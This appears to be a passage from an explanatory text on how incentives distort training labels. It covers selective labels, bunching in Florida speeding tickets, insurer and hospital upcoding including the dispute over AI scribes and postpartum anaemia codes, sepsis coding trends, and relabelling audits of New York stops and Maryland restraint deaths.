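The problem is widespread. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it for bail. When a defendant stays in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have missed court or committed another crime, the two outcomes that bail risk tools are meant to predict. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies in which the same problem arose in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial audits and content moderation.

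*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if the decision-maker saw information that the data lack, the analysis can give only partial answers, like the range from 6% to 86%. To get a single answer, the analyst must assume that the recorded features account for who was selected and that every kind of case had some chance of selection. The first assumption fails when selection depends on something unrecorded, like the bulge under the jacket.

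Differences between decision-makers can narrow the range. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this approach. Suppose one officer searches 200 of 1,000 drivers and finds 60 weapons, while a colleague who meets similar drivers searches 400 and finds 68. If the colleague would have searched everyone the first officer did, the extra 200 searches found 8 weapons, a rate of 4%. This is an estimate for drivers who look less suspicious, but the rate among the 600 whom neither officer would search remains unknown.

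Another approach uses the experts' decision as the label where experts almost always decide the same way, and the observed outcome everywhere else. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes were visible only for reports that staff chose to investigate. The approach beat the alternatives except where the experts shared a bias. That exception is serious when the people writing the labels have a stake in them, because colleagues tend to share the same stake.

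### When observers disagree about the encounter

So far, we have assumed that the model should predict a fact that someone could in principle establish. Graham, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles*, reject that assumption for much of what happens in a traffic stop. They are working with the city's police department to build tools that analyse body-camera footage.

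Graham and colleagues have a strong case. An officer and a driver can experience the same words differently without either being mistaken or lying. If developers insist on one true account, they have to choose whose it is, and Graham and colleagues argue that this choice has historically "privileged the perspectives of the powerful". Police departments buy the tools and often own the footage, so they can block work they dislike, while drivers have no comparable influence. Choosing a disinterested person to write the labels could still favor the department if that person happened to share its view of respectful treatment.

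The team therefore began by asking people what mattered to them, surveying and interviewing residents and community organisations and interviewing current and former officers. They also studied police training. From this they developed labels for how officers and drivers explain themselves, how respectful they are, and how they give or respond to directions. A varied group of annotators then applies the labels to footage.

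The team plans to train on *soft labels*, which record the distribution of annotators' answers, rather than on the majority vote. If six out of ten annotators call an officer respectful, the label is 0.6. A majority vote would give that officer the same label as one whom all ten called respectful.

This approach suits judgements with no agreed standard, such as whether an officer was polite. The annotators also watch recordings of other people's stops, so they have less at stake than the people involved, although police annotators may still care how their profession looks. But a soft label depends on the mix of annotators. If 80% of officers and 40% of residents call a stop respectful, the average is 60% with equal numbers of each and 70% with three officers for every resident. Keeping a separate figure for each group avoids this problem and shows where the groups disagree.

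The approach does not suit events. If an officer reports a weapon and the driver denies having one, a label of 0.5 may fairly summarise the testimony, but the driver either had a weapon or did not. Treating the report and the denial as two perspectives would also let each side move the label by misreporting. The approach partly suits the question of whether suspicion was reasonable. The law sets a standard for judges to apply, so the officer's and driver's accounts are evidence for that judgement. Judges may still disagree, and a soft label could record how they split.

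### Choosing what the model may use

When a label is a proxy for the target, an extra predictor can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the target. Developers often give a model every available predictor and expect it to ignore the useless ones, which works if the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the predictors.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, because offences there are more likely to lead to arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, that person is also less likely to reoffend but more likely to be rearrested. A model trained on arrests will raise the person's risk score for living there, when it should lower it.

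Their rule is to exclude a predictor if, among people who are alike on the other predictors, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the target, or the reverse. (The proof assumes that the predictor enters the model linearly.) The reason is visible in the mean squared error against the target. Adding a predictor *Z* to existing predictors *X* changes that error by

E[Var(*c* | *X*)] − 2 E[Cov(*c*, *Y* | *X*)],

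where *c* is the prediction with *Z* included and *Y* is the target. The first term is the cost of spreading the predictions out, and the second is the benefit if they spread in the right direction. If the new predictions have no relation to the target beyond what *X* already explains, only the cost remains.

The invented police force is such a case, since the true rate of force is 20% with or without witnesses. A model given the witness field predicts 19% for encounters with witnesses and 10% for those without, so it is off by 1 point in half of the encounters and by 10 in the other half. A model without the field predicts 14.5% throughout and is off by 5.5 points. The average squared error is 50.5 for the first model and 30.25 for the second, but the first would score better if tested against the officers' reports. The witness field should still stay in the dataset, because it is needed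 to detect and correct the under-reporting.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 predictors and the other on 128, which left out demographics and past costs. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients.

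The rule is hard to apply because it requires knowing how a predictor relates to the target, and the target is usually unrecorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate who went on to offend. Including the location of the arrest improved predictions under some assumptions about crime and worsened them under others. They suggest collecting the true target for a small group where possible, even one too small to train on.

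Predictors can also change once money depends on them. Medicare's administrators removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from their 2024 payment formula partly because insurers could too easily record more of them. Kaur and colleagues show that dropping the diagnoses that are easiest to inflate is often not the best response. In their model, an insurer weighs the extra payment against the cost of changing the record. If a diagnosis has weight *w* in the formula and moving it by an amount *a* costs ½*ha*², the insurer gains most by moving it *w*/*h*. This raises the prediction by *w*²/*h*, so halving the weight cuts that increase to a quarter.

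A diagnosis that predicts well may be worth keeping at a reduced weight, particularly if the other diagnoses are about as easy to inflate. Dropping it makes more sense when a related predictor that is harder to inflate contains much of the same information. In a simulation of 5,000 patients, Kaur and colleagues jointly chose which diagnoses to keep and how much to shrink their weights. Their formula had about 40% less error after upcoding than one that kept every diagnosis and only shrank the weights. It also did better than a formula that dropped the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to intensive coding.

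That result assumes that we know how difficult manipulation is and have training data from before anyone had a reason to manipulate. Teams whose labels are shaped by incentives rarely have either, so when they have a choice, it is usually safer to use a predictor that the label's author cannot influence. For example, an oxygen reading is better than a diagnosis, and a dispatch log is better than an officer's description of the scene.

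Another risk arises when the same people shape both a predictor and the label. In the invented hospital, the documentation specialist's query would predict the respiratory-failure label extremely well, because the query led the doctor to write the diagnosis. A model that used the query would score highly on held-back cases by learning how the hospital prepares its bills.

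## Testing whether incentives moved the labels

A label history can show that an author had a reason to distort a label, but many people with such a reason still record what they saw. The most direct check is to collect *reference labels*, which are labels for the same cases from someone without the author's stake. These are expensive, but four tests work without them. Each test looks for a pattern that a stake would leave in the records, and each pattern has an innocent explanation that must be ruled out first.

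### Values that pile up beside a threshold

Sometimes the stakes change abruptly at a threshold. In Florida, a driver caught at 10 miles per hour over the limit pays about $75 more than one caught at 9 over. Highway patrol officers usually know the driver's speed before the stop, but they can write a lower one on the ticket. Drivers' real speeds vary smoothly, so if officers record them honestly, tickets for 9 and 10 over should be about equally common. *Bunching* is a surplus of labels on the favourable side of a threshold, with a gap on the other side.

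In *A Few Bad Apples?*, Goncalves and Mello (2018) looked for bunching in the speeds on 1,142,628 speeding tickets that 1,591 Florida officers wrote between 2005 and 2015. About 30% of the tickets were for exactly 9 mph over the limit, and very few were for 8 or 10.

Drivers who know the fines might deliberately stay at 9 over. But a third of the officers wrote fewer than 2% of their tickets at that speed, and they would have met those drivers too. Rounding is another innocent explanation, since officers without a radar gun often estimate. That would produce a pile at 10, though, and the tickets have a gap there. (They do have smaller piles at higher multiples of five, which disappear among tickets that record the use of a radar gun.)

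The officers who never bunch also provide a baseline for estimating the size of the effect. The other two thirds, the lenient officers, wrote about 45% of their tickets at 9 over. If both groups stop similar drivers, at least 43 of every 100 tickets from the lenient officers list a speed lower than the real one.

Bunching shows that the fine affected the label, but it doesn't show what the officer gained. Florida officers get no share of the fines, and some may reduce the speeds they record out of kindness. Goncalves and Mello found that officers reduce speeds partly based on whether the driver is likely to contest the ticket, which can require the officer to go to traffic court.

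If every author's values bunch near a threshold, an analyst can fit a smooth curve to the counts further away and measure how far the counts near the threshold rise above it. In the invented hospital, suppose the insurer paid for respiratory failure only when blood oxygen was below 90%. Too many readings of 88% and 89% and too few of 90% and 91% would be a warning sign. Pollution auditors' readings bunched just below a legal limit are a similar case. The test doesn't work on a yes-or-no label, such as whether a report mentions force, because there are no nearby values to compare.

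### Authors who receive similar cases

If two authors receive the same kinds of cases, their labels should be similar on average. If the averages still differ, something other than the cases is affecting at least one author's labels. But labels can also differ because the authors receive different cases. A doctor at a cancer centre will record more cancer than a family doctor, regardless of what either earns from the diagnosis.

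Goncalves and Mello had to rule out this explanation before they could treat the strict officers' tickets as a record of true speeds. Across the whole state, strict and lenient officers met different drivers. Hispanic drivers, for example, tended to get their tickets in places where officers were strict with everyone. But among tickets from the same county, time and type of road, a driver's characteristics barely predicted whether a strict or lenient officer wrote the ticket. The two groups also wrote about the same number of tickets a day.

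The comparison showed that lenient officers were about 6 percentage points more likely to reduce the recorded speed for a white driver than for a Black or Hispanic one. Strict officers recorded minority drivers as only 0.39 miles per hour faster than white drivers, after adjustment for county and driver characteristics. A model trained on all the tickets would therefore overestimate the difference in how fast the groups drive.

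Some officers will look biased by chance, especially those who wrote few tickets. But the estimates for individual officers had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points and an average standard error of 1.4 points, so chance explains very little of the spread. The published version, *A Few Bad Apples?* (2021), estimates that 42% of officers discriminate.

Comparing similar cases doesn't rule out every innocent explanation. A doctor who records more illness may be better at finding it, and separating that skill from a greater willingness to record illness requires modeling both. The test also misses any bias shared by everyone who writes the labels. If every hospital in a region inflates a diagnosis by the same amount, comparing the hospitals won't reveal it. The Florida data had the unusual advantage of including a large group who apparently didn't shade their labels at all.

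### Ranking authors by how strongly they game a payment rule

Most datasets have no such group, and their label authors see different cases. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) develops a version of the author comparison for this situation. Its main example is upcoding by health insurers, where an auditor with time to investigate only a few insurers wants to start with the worst.

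The method begins with a model of what each insurer wants. If an insurer's customers have a condition at the true rate *d\**, it chooses the reported rate *d* that maximises

*R*(*d*) − *λ* *c*(*d* − *d\**),

where *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of departing from the truth, and *λ* is how strongly that cost deters this insurer. A low *λ* means an insurer that games readily. In the simplest case, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice is then to report *d\** + 1/(2*λ*).

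Chang and colleagues give an example with two insurers, A and B. The last row extends it with the same formula:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of the condition | 5% | 12% |
| Deterrence, *λ* | 10 | 30 |
| Exaggeration, 1/(2*λ*) | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Rate it would report for B's customers | 17% | 13.7% |

An auditor who looked only at reported rates would investigate B, although A exaggerates three times as much. The auditor also can't work out *λ* from the reports, because a reported rate of 10% could come from an insurer whose reported cases are all real or from one that invented every case. But if both insurers had the same customers, the one with the lower *λ* would always report the higher rate. Chang and colleagues prove that comparing the rates insurers would report for the same customers ranks the insurers correctly, though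 it doesn't show how much any of them exaggerates.

No insurer reports on another's customers, so the method has to estimate what each insurer would have reported for them. This requires *conditional exchangeability*, the causal assumption that among people with the same recorded characteristics, which insurer someone has is unrelated to the diagnosis that any given insurer would report for them. If A attracts people who are sicker in ways the data don't show, A will appear to be exaggerating even if it isn't. Every kind of customer must also have some chance of being with every insurer, because otherwise there is nothing to compare. The method also assumes that insurers face the same payment rule and the same form of cost, that they only exaggerate upwards, and that gaming explains all the remaining difference between them.

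The estimation then takes three steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data to predict whether a person gets the diagnosis, from the person's characteristics and the insurer's identity.
2. For each pair of insurers, use the model to predict the diagnoses of held-back customers twice, changing only the insurer, and average the difference.
3. Sort the insurers by these comparisons, with the one that would report the most at the top.

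The version that did best in the simulations also weights the training cases so that each insurer's customers resemble everyone else's.

Chang and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with 20 insurers and 500 customers each. When insurers' customers differed strongly, auditing the seven insurers the method ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for unusual records. Ranking by reported rates did worse than a random order when the differences were strongest, because the worst offenders in the simulation had the healthiest customers. When all insurers had similar customers, the new method had no advantage. The simulation satisfied the causal assumptions by design, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method works when those assumptions fail.

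For a real case, the team used claims from traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, which pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Private insurers' claims are hard to obtain, so the team treated each state as one "agent". They used the 2018 characteristics and diagnoses of 37,893 patients to predict who would have a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, and ranked the states.

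Nobody knows the true ranking, so they checked theirs against 104 statistics on each state's health system. Four of the five strongest positive correlations were with measures of how common for-profit providers are, which fits earlier suspicions about what drives upcoding. But the correlations were weak, at 0.29 or less, and only one of those five was significant at the 5% level. With 104 statistics, about five would reach that level by chance.

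The patient characteristics used in the adjustment include diagnoses from 2018, which the same doctors and hospitals wrote with the same stake. If a state's doctors exaggerate every year, their patients will look sicker in 2018 than they were, and the adjustment will treat part of the exaggeration in 2019 as real illness.

Chang and colleagues present the Medicare result as exploratory, which seems right. The method is useful for deciding whom to audit first, but it can't show that anyone cheated. They also warn that a ranking could lead to unfounded accusations against people with little power to answer them, and suggest running the method alongside existing audits for a while without acting on its results.

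The stake is more direct in Medicare Advantage. Congress's Medicare advisers have reported large overpayments to the program's private plans because of upcoding, according to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The association also cites a March 2026 settlement in which the insurer Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million over upcoding allegations. Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million in a similar case. Settlements don't prove the allegations, and hospitals have their own reasons for publicising them. A good test would follow people who move from traditional Medicare to one of these plans and check whether their recorded diagnoses jump while their laboratory results stay the same.

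### Before and after the stake changes

Comparing the same people's labels before and after their stake changes avoids having to compare different people. If the labels change too, and nothing else did, the stake is the likely cause.

Suppose the invented police force gives every officer a body camera. Leaving force out of a report is now risky even when there are no witnesses, so the reporting rate in unwitnessed encounters rises from 50% to 95%. The share of those encounters with a report that mentions force rises from 10% to 19%. The share for witnessed encounters stays at 19%, because officers were already being watched.

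Something other than the incentive could have changed at the same time. A new form with a box for force, for example, might also increase reporting, but it would probably do so whether or not there were witnesses. Encounters with witnesses therefore serve as the comparison group, and the estimated effect is the 9-point rise in encounters without witnesses minus the zero rise in encounters with them.

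A comparison group doesn't help if the change in stake also affects the event being labeled. Officers on camera may use less force. Suppose the true rate of force in encounters without witnesses fell from 20% to 12%, while the share of those incidents that officers reported rose from 50% to 95%. Reports would rise only from 10% to 11.4% of encounters, and the test would barely detect the change in reporting. Cameras also let officers refresh their memories, which improves the evidence as well as changing the stake.

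Clinicians' use of AI scribes is a much messier example. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* followed six large US health systems that had announced they were using scribes. American doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, and higher levels pay more. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the top two levels rose in all six systems, by 7 to 12 percentage points for existing patients and by about 12 to 20 points for new ones.

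These figures can't show how much of the rise came from scribes, because there is no comparison group. Most scribes arrived late in the period, and the rules for choosing a level changed in 2021 to depend on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the time spent, with less emphasis on the patient's history and examination. An earlier Trilliant Health analysis found that in physician offices generally, the share of visits at the second-highest level for existing patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That measure is slightly different, but it suggests that much of the rise would have happened without scribes.

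Even a clean comparison of diagnoses before and after doctors start using a scribe would leave open whether the financial stake affected the labels. A scribe makes a diagnosis easier to document without changing what it pays, so doctors may record more true conditions that they used to leave out and more doubtful ones that pay.

### A trend the author does not control

If a label tracks a real event, it should rise and fall with other signs of that event. *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail. Sepsis appeared to be growing much more common, judging by hospitals' billing claims.

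Rhee and colleagues built a second measure from medical records. A patient counted as having sepsis if staff took a blood culture, gave new antibiotics for at least four days (or fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and recorded a sign of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine in the blood. Between 2009 and 2014, sepsis rose by 0.6% a year by this measure, or about 3% over the five years, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. In the claims, it rose by 10.3% a year, or about 63% over the same period.

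The second measure has to be outside the control of whoever writes the label, which is hard to arrange. High lactate in the blood is a standard sign of sepsis, but Rhee and colleagues left it out of the trend because doctors were ordering more lactate tests every year, and more tests find more high readings even if patients are no sicker. Doctors also decide who gets blood cultures and antibiotics, so the clinical measure isn't fully independent of them, though giving someone four days of antibiotics to support a bill is a much bigger step than adding a word to a note.

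The main innocent explanation is that the labels had become more complete. Physicians who reviewed 510 patients' full records found that billing codes had identified only 32% of true sepsis cases, though about 75% of the patients with a code did have sepsis, so hospitals had many true cases left to add. Death rates also fell faster among patients with a sepsis code than among those who met the clinical definition, as expected if hospitals began to code milder cases. The meaning of the code changed, but the added codes may well have been true, and the trend alone can't show that money was the reason.

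Codes can also drift the other way. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* found that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose 2.8% a year when measured by clinical criteria but fell 2.9% or 4.0% when measured by diagnosis codes, depending on which codes the researchers counted. A model trained on either country's codes would have learned a false trend.

### The dispute over scribes and anaemia

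American insurers used a test of this kind to argue that AI was inflating hospital bills. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, analysed claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers between April 2022 and March 2025. They focused on anaemia after childbirth, which can follow heavy bleeding. Recording the anaemia can raise the hospital's payment. Serious cases often need a blood transfusion, which also appears in the claims.

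They divided hospitals by whether the share of maternity admissions with the anaemia code had grown by more than 30%. The last two rows are calculated from their figures:

| | Fast growth in the code | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions coded with anaemia, spring 2022 | 4.0% | 7.9% |
| Admissions coded with anaemia, early 2025 | 12.3% | 8.2% |
| Admissions with a transfusion, spring 2022 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
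| Admissions with a transfusion, early 2025 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Transfusions per 100 anaemia codes, spring 2022 | 20 | 14 |
| Transfusions per 100 anaemia codes, early 2025 | 10 | 13 |

In the fast-growing group, the codes tripled while transfusions rose by only 0.4 points. This is fairly strong evidence that the code came to cover milder cases, or women who weren't anaemic at all. But these hospitals started well below the others, so about half of the rise only brought them level, which fits with earlier under-recording. It is harder to explain the other half by under-recording, because it put them well above the others.

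One insurer also audited maternity records at a hospital system where anaemia coding had grown especially fast, from 2.9% of maternity admissions in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for anaemia. If that share applies to all the 2024 codes, fewer than 4.7% of admissions had a valid one. That could still be more than in 2022, so the system may have found more real anaemia while adding a far larger number of unsupported codes. The insurer chose the criteria and the doctor who helped with the audit, and it picked an extreme case.

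The evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals in their data used AI, so they relied on surveys and press releases showing that such tools were spreading at the time. Coding had also been rising for years before the tools spread. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* says that only some hospitals' documentation specialists review maternity cases, and that those who do often record this kind of anaemia. A hospital that began such reviews in 2023 could have seen a sudden jump without any AI, though incentives could still have shaped the extra codes.

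Hospitals and software companies reply that the notes have become more complete. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs*, reports that vendors argue their tools can correct years of under-documentation. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reports that providers also say a woman can have anaemia without needing a transfusion. That is a good objection to using transfusions as the only measure, but it doesn't explain why the mix of cases changed so much in three years.

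The American Hospital Association's other arguments are weak here. It attributes higher coding partly to an ageing population, which can't explain a tripling among women giving birth. It also cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But the index depends on hospitals' diagnosis codes, so inflated codes would also raise it.

Financial incentives can influence labels without a conspiracy. Hospitals with the same payment rules have the same reasons to buy tools that find billable diagnoses, and Trilliant Health accepts that vendors advertise higher payments. Trilliant Health argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy across unrelated health systems, but that argument doesn't rule out the influence of shared incentives.

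Insurers and hospitals both have money at stake in the answer. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association and some of its member insurers own the research organisation behind the anaemia study (BenefitsPRO, 2026), and the association's members pay the bills in question. In September 2026 the association estimated that more complex coding had cost its members $942 million between 2023 and 2025. Hospitals keep the extra revenue. Bruce (2026) reports in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* that one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month.

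Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. Hashmi accepted that some of the new coding may be correct but thought upcoding more likely. Hashmi's question is the author-comparison test, which needs evidence that the patients really are similar.

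### Data that would separate the two readings

Claims alone can't settle the dispute. Take an invented hospital with 10,000 births a year, where anaemia codes rise from 400 to 1,230, the same rates as in the fast-growing group. Suppose a blood test shows who is anaemic:

| | Fuller notes: before | Fuller notes: after | Inflated codes: before | Inflated codes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with anaemia | 1,200 | 1,200 | 500 | 500 |
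| Codes for women with anaemia | 390 | 1,140 | 390 | 450 |
| Codes for women without it | 10 | 90 | 10 | 780 |
| All anaemia codes | 400 | 1,230 | 400 | 1,230 |

The bottom row is the same in both scenarios. In the first, the reporting rate rises from 32.5% to 95%, and most of the new labels are true. In the second, the false-report rate rises from 0.1% to 8.2%, and most of the new labels are false. In either scenario, a model trained on codes from both years would learn from an inconsistent label, but a team would want to keep the later codes in the first and distrust them in the second.

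Blood results for every birth, with or without a code, would therefore help most. The hospital would need to have tested the same share of women throughout, to avoid the problem Rhee and colleagues had with lactate. Hospitals and insurers would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as anaemia. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), the insurers complain that such diagnoses may rest on a single laboratory value. If one low reading is enough for the hospitals but not for the insurers, they disagree about the definition of anaemia, and better measurement won't resolve that.

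To find out whether software caused the change, researchers would need to know when each hospital switched on each tool, and whether the tool only wrote notes or also suggested codes. They could then compare hospitals that adopted a tool early with similar ones that adopted it later. If the jump followed the switch-on date at each hospital, it would be hard to attribute to a national rule change or to sicker patients.

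Comparing insurers would help researchers tell whether payment influenced the codes. Some insurers may pay the same for a birth with or without anaemia. If anaemia codes rose only for patients whose insurers pay more, more complete notes would be a poor explanation. An equal rise in both groups would be less informative, because a hospital may use the same software and staff for everyone. Researchers could also look at diagnoses that never affect payment. A tool that only makes notes more complete should add those too, so a rise confined to diagnoses that increase payment would suggest that payment influenced the codes.

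## Getting disinterested labels for a sample of cases

A blood test could settle much of the dispute over anaemia because billing staff can't change the reading. Most labels can't be checked with such a test, so someone has to judge the evidence again. In a *relabelling audit*, reviewers do this for a sample of cases and write reference labels. The sample is usually too small to train a model on, but it can show how often the original labels are wrong and in which direction.

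### Drawing cases where the author reported nothing

When an officer leaves out a use of force, the report looks like one of an uneventful encounter. In the invented police force, officers filed 5,000 reports on encounters without witnesses, and 500 of those reports mention force. An audit of those 500 would confirm every one. The 500 reports in which officers left out force are all among the other 4,500.

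Suppose dashboard cameras recorded these encounters but nobody normally watches the footage. Auditors draw 400 of the 4,500 at random, and reviewers find force in 44 of them, or 11%. The rest is arithmetic:

1. If 11% of all 4,500 encounters involved force, officers left out about 495 uses of it.
2. The standard error of the 11% is √(0.11 × 0.89 ÷ 400), or 1.56 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from 7.9% to 14.1%.
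3. Those percentages of 4,500 give 357 to 633 hidden cases.
4. Adding the 500 reported cases and dividing by 5,000 gives a true rate of 17.1% to 22.7%.

This interval is much wider than the one from half a million of the officers' own labels, but it contains the true 20%. It also puts the reporting rate between 44% and 58%, and a team needs that rate to correct the other labels.

A random sample from all 5,000 encounters would need about 800 reviews for an equally narrow interval, because it would make no use of the 500 reports in which officers admit force. Those 500 still need a small check, in case officers sometimes report force that never happened. If reviewers look at 50 and confirm them all, probably no more than 6% of the 500 are false. Hospitals are suspected of adding anaemia diagnoses, so most of the reviews for those codes should go to women who have the code.

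### Keeping the original report until last

A written account can change what people take from a recording. In one experiment, a false police report misled people who had watched the video of the encounter. A reviewer who has read that a driver "lunged" will look for a lunge, and blurry footage rarely rules one out. The reviewer's mistake then favors the same side as the officer's, so the audit underestimates the bias it is meant to measure.

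Experts are also open to this kind of influence. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025), reporting on an audit of deaths during restraint, cites a study in which fingerprint examiners sometimes reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints, depending on whether they believed the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, medical examiners given identical injuries and medical history more often called a child's death a homicide if the child was Black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother.

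Sometimes reviewers need the report. American police may stop someone only on "reasonable suspicion" of a crime, and the report may be the only record of what the officer knew. In *sequential unmasking*, reviewers watch the recording and write down what happened, then read the report and judge whether the officer had good enough reason. They may revise their earlier answer, but the auditors keep both versions to see how much the report influenced the reviewers.

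Auditors should also hide the officer's name and whether the officer reported force. If reviewers know that officers reported no force in any of a batch's cases, they may start looking for force the officers concealed, so each batch should include some cases in which officers reported force.

### Choosing reviewers and a rule of agreement

Reviewers need to be able to interpret the evidence and to have no stake in the answer. Officers from the same force have the skill, but they may suffer for a finding against a colleague. A lawyer who is suing the force stands to gain from such a finding. Retired professionals and specialists from elsewhere are usually better choices, provided they are paid the same whatever they find and disclose any earlier work for either side.

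Even disinterested reviewers make mistakes, and false alarms matter a lot when hidden cases are rare. A reviewer who wrongly sees force in 2% of encounters without it would add about 80 imaginary cases to the estimate for the 4,500. If each reviewer also spots 90% of real force, and they err independently, three rules compare like this:

| Rule for recording force | Real force found | False alarms per 1,000 encounters without force |
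|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20 |
| Two reviewers, and both must see it | 81% | 0.4 |
| Two reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 97% | 1.2 |

Using a third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same answers as a majority vote of three, but most cases need only two reviews. Neither method helps if a sleeve covered the camera lens, since all three reviewers would miss the same thing. Reviewers should write down their answers before they discuss a case, because otherwise one confident person can persuade the others.

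### Retired judges and New York's street stops

In 2013 a federal court ruled that New York's stop-and-frisk practices were unconstitutional and appointed a monitor for the police department. The current monitor, Denerstein, sent the court an audit by Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen, researchers at the City University of New York (*CUNY ISLG Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk*, 2025). For the audit, a team of retired state judges reviewed body-camera recordings from March to May 2022.

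A person counts as stopped if a reasonable person in that position would not feel free to leave. Officers must file a stop report for everyone they stop and label each recording by type of encounter. Doherty and Chen used these labels and reports to sort encounters into groups, then sampled each group at random. After they removed unsuitable cases, such as car stops and incomplete footage, they had 1,453 encounters that officers had labelled or reported as a stop, 622 that officers had labelled as low-level questioning, and 58 arrests or summonses with no stop report.

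Two judges reviewed each encounter, and a third joined if they disagreed about whether officers had stopped someone or whether the officers had acted lawfully. In the group that officers had marked as stops, a quarter of the people needed a third judge. Two judges had to agree on any finding.

That group contained 1,569 people whom officers had stopped, and 365 of them, or 23%, had no stop report. To avoid overcounting, the researchers had searched again for reports that officers at the scene had filed within 48 hours, and found 26 they had failed to match. The supervisors did worse, finding that 11 of 1,178 reported stops lacked reasonable suspicion, while the judges found 117.

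Judges found an unreported stop in only 3% of the low-level encounters, but officers had labelled about 200,000 encounters as low-level in two months. In the sample, 62% of these met the study's criteria, and 3% of the eligible ones is about 3,700 encounters. The same calculation for encounters marked as stops gives about 1,800 that really contained one. So, leaving arrests aside, officers had recorded no stop in perhaps two-thirds of the encounters that contained one. An audit of stop reports alone would have missed all of these. The estimate is rough, since 3% of 622 is only about 19 encounters.

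The evidence that officers left out reports to protect themselves is weak. For 272 of the 365 people without a report, an officer had labelled a recording of the encounter as a stop, which an officer trying to hide the stop would be unlikely to do. Among stops that ended without an arrest or summons, the judges found 29% unconstitutional whether or not a report existed. We would expect a higher rate among the unreported stops if officers were hiding illegal ones. Forgetfulness and dislike of paperwork could explain many of the missing reports.

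The judges read the officers' stop reports along with the footage, and the researchers acknowledge that this can affect the judges' decisions. The researchers left the 26 people with late-matched reports out of the analysis of lawfulness because the judges hadn't seen those reports. A persuasive report may have led judges to excuse some bad stops, though a thin one could have counted against the officer. Judges reached no finding for about 17% of unreported stops, compared with about 6% of reported ones. Asking judges for a verdict before and after they read the report would have separated these effects.

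The sampling also had a gap, because the researchers dropped 110,612 encounters (29% of those they had assembled) in which no officer had given any recording a main category and no report matched. An officer who wanted to avoid attention might well leave the label blank, so a future audit should sample that group too.

### Twelve pathologists and Maryland's restraint deaths

David Fowler led Maryland's medical examiner's office from 2003 to 2019. In 2021 he testified at the trial of the police officer Derek Chauvin that George Floyd's death should be classed as "undetermined". More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of deaths in custody that the office had handled under Fowler.

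American medical examiners class each death as natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. Their professional guide defines homicide as a death from another person's deliberate act to cause fear, harm or death. This definition doesn't require an intent to kill or imply that anyone committed a crime. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that police chased 19-year-old Anton Black in 2018, stunned him with a Taser and held him face down for six minutes. The medical examiner's office ruled his death an accident, but all three of the audit's reviewers called it a homicide.

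The audit's designers searched the office's list of 1,313 deaths in custody for words associated with restraint, and looked in public databases for cases missing from the list. They ended up with 87 unexpected deaths that occurred while police or other people were restraining the person, or soon after.

The people preparing the case files blacked out names, the office's conclusions and any clue to the dead person's race, including hair and eye colour. On forms, they covered the whole race field so that the size of the black box wouldn't reveal the answer. They put autopsy photographs in a separate file. They couldn't hide whether the police were involved, because reviewers needed details, such as handcuffs, that revealed it.

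Thirty-six pathologists applied to be reviewers. The state rejected 13 for conflicts of interest or other concerns and hired 12, whom it paid by the hour. Three of them reviewed each death, including at least one from the United States and one from another country. Each gave an opinion alone before looking at the photographs, and could revise it afterwards. Reviewers changed their opinion on the manner of death in only 9 of 255 reviews, so seeing the person's skin colour seems to have made little difference.

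The three reviewers agreed from the start on 38 of the 87 deaths. They discussed the other 49 by video call and still disagreed on 13. They saw the office's ruling only after that, and then said whether it was reasonable.

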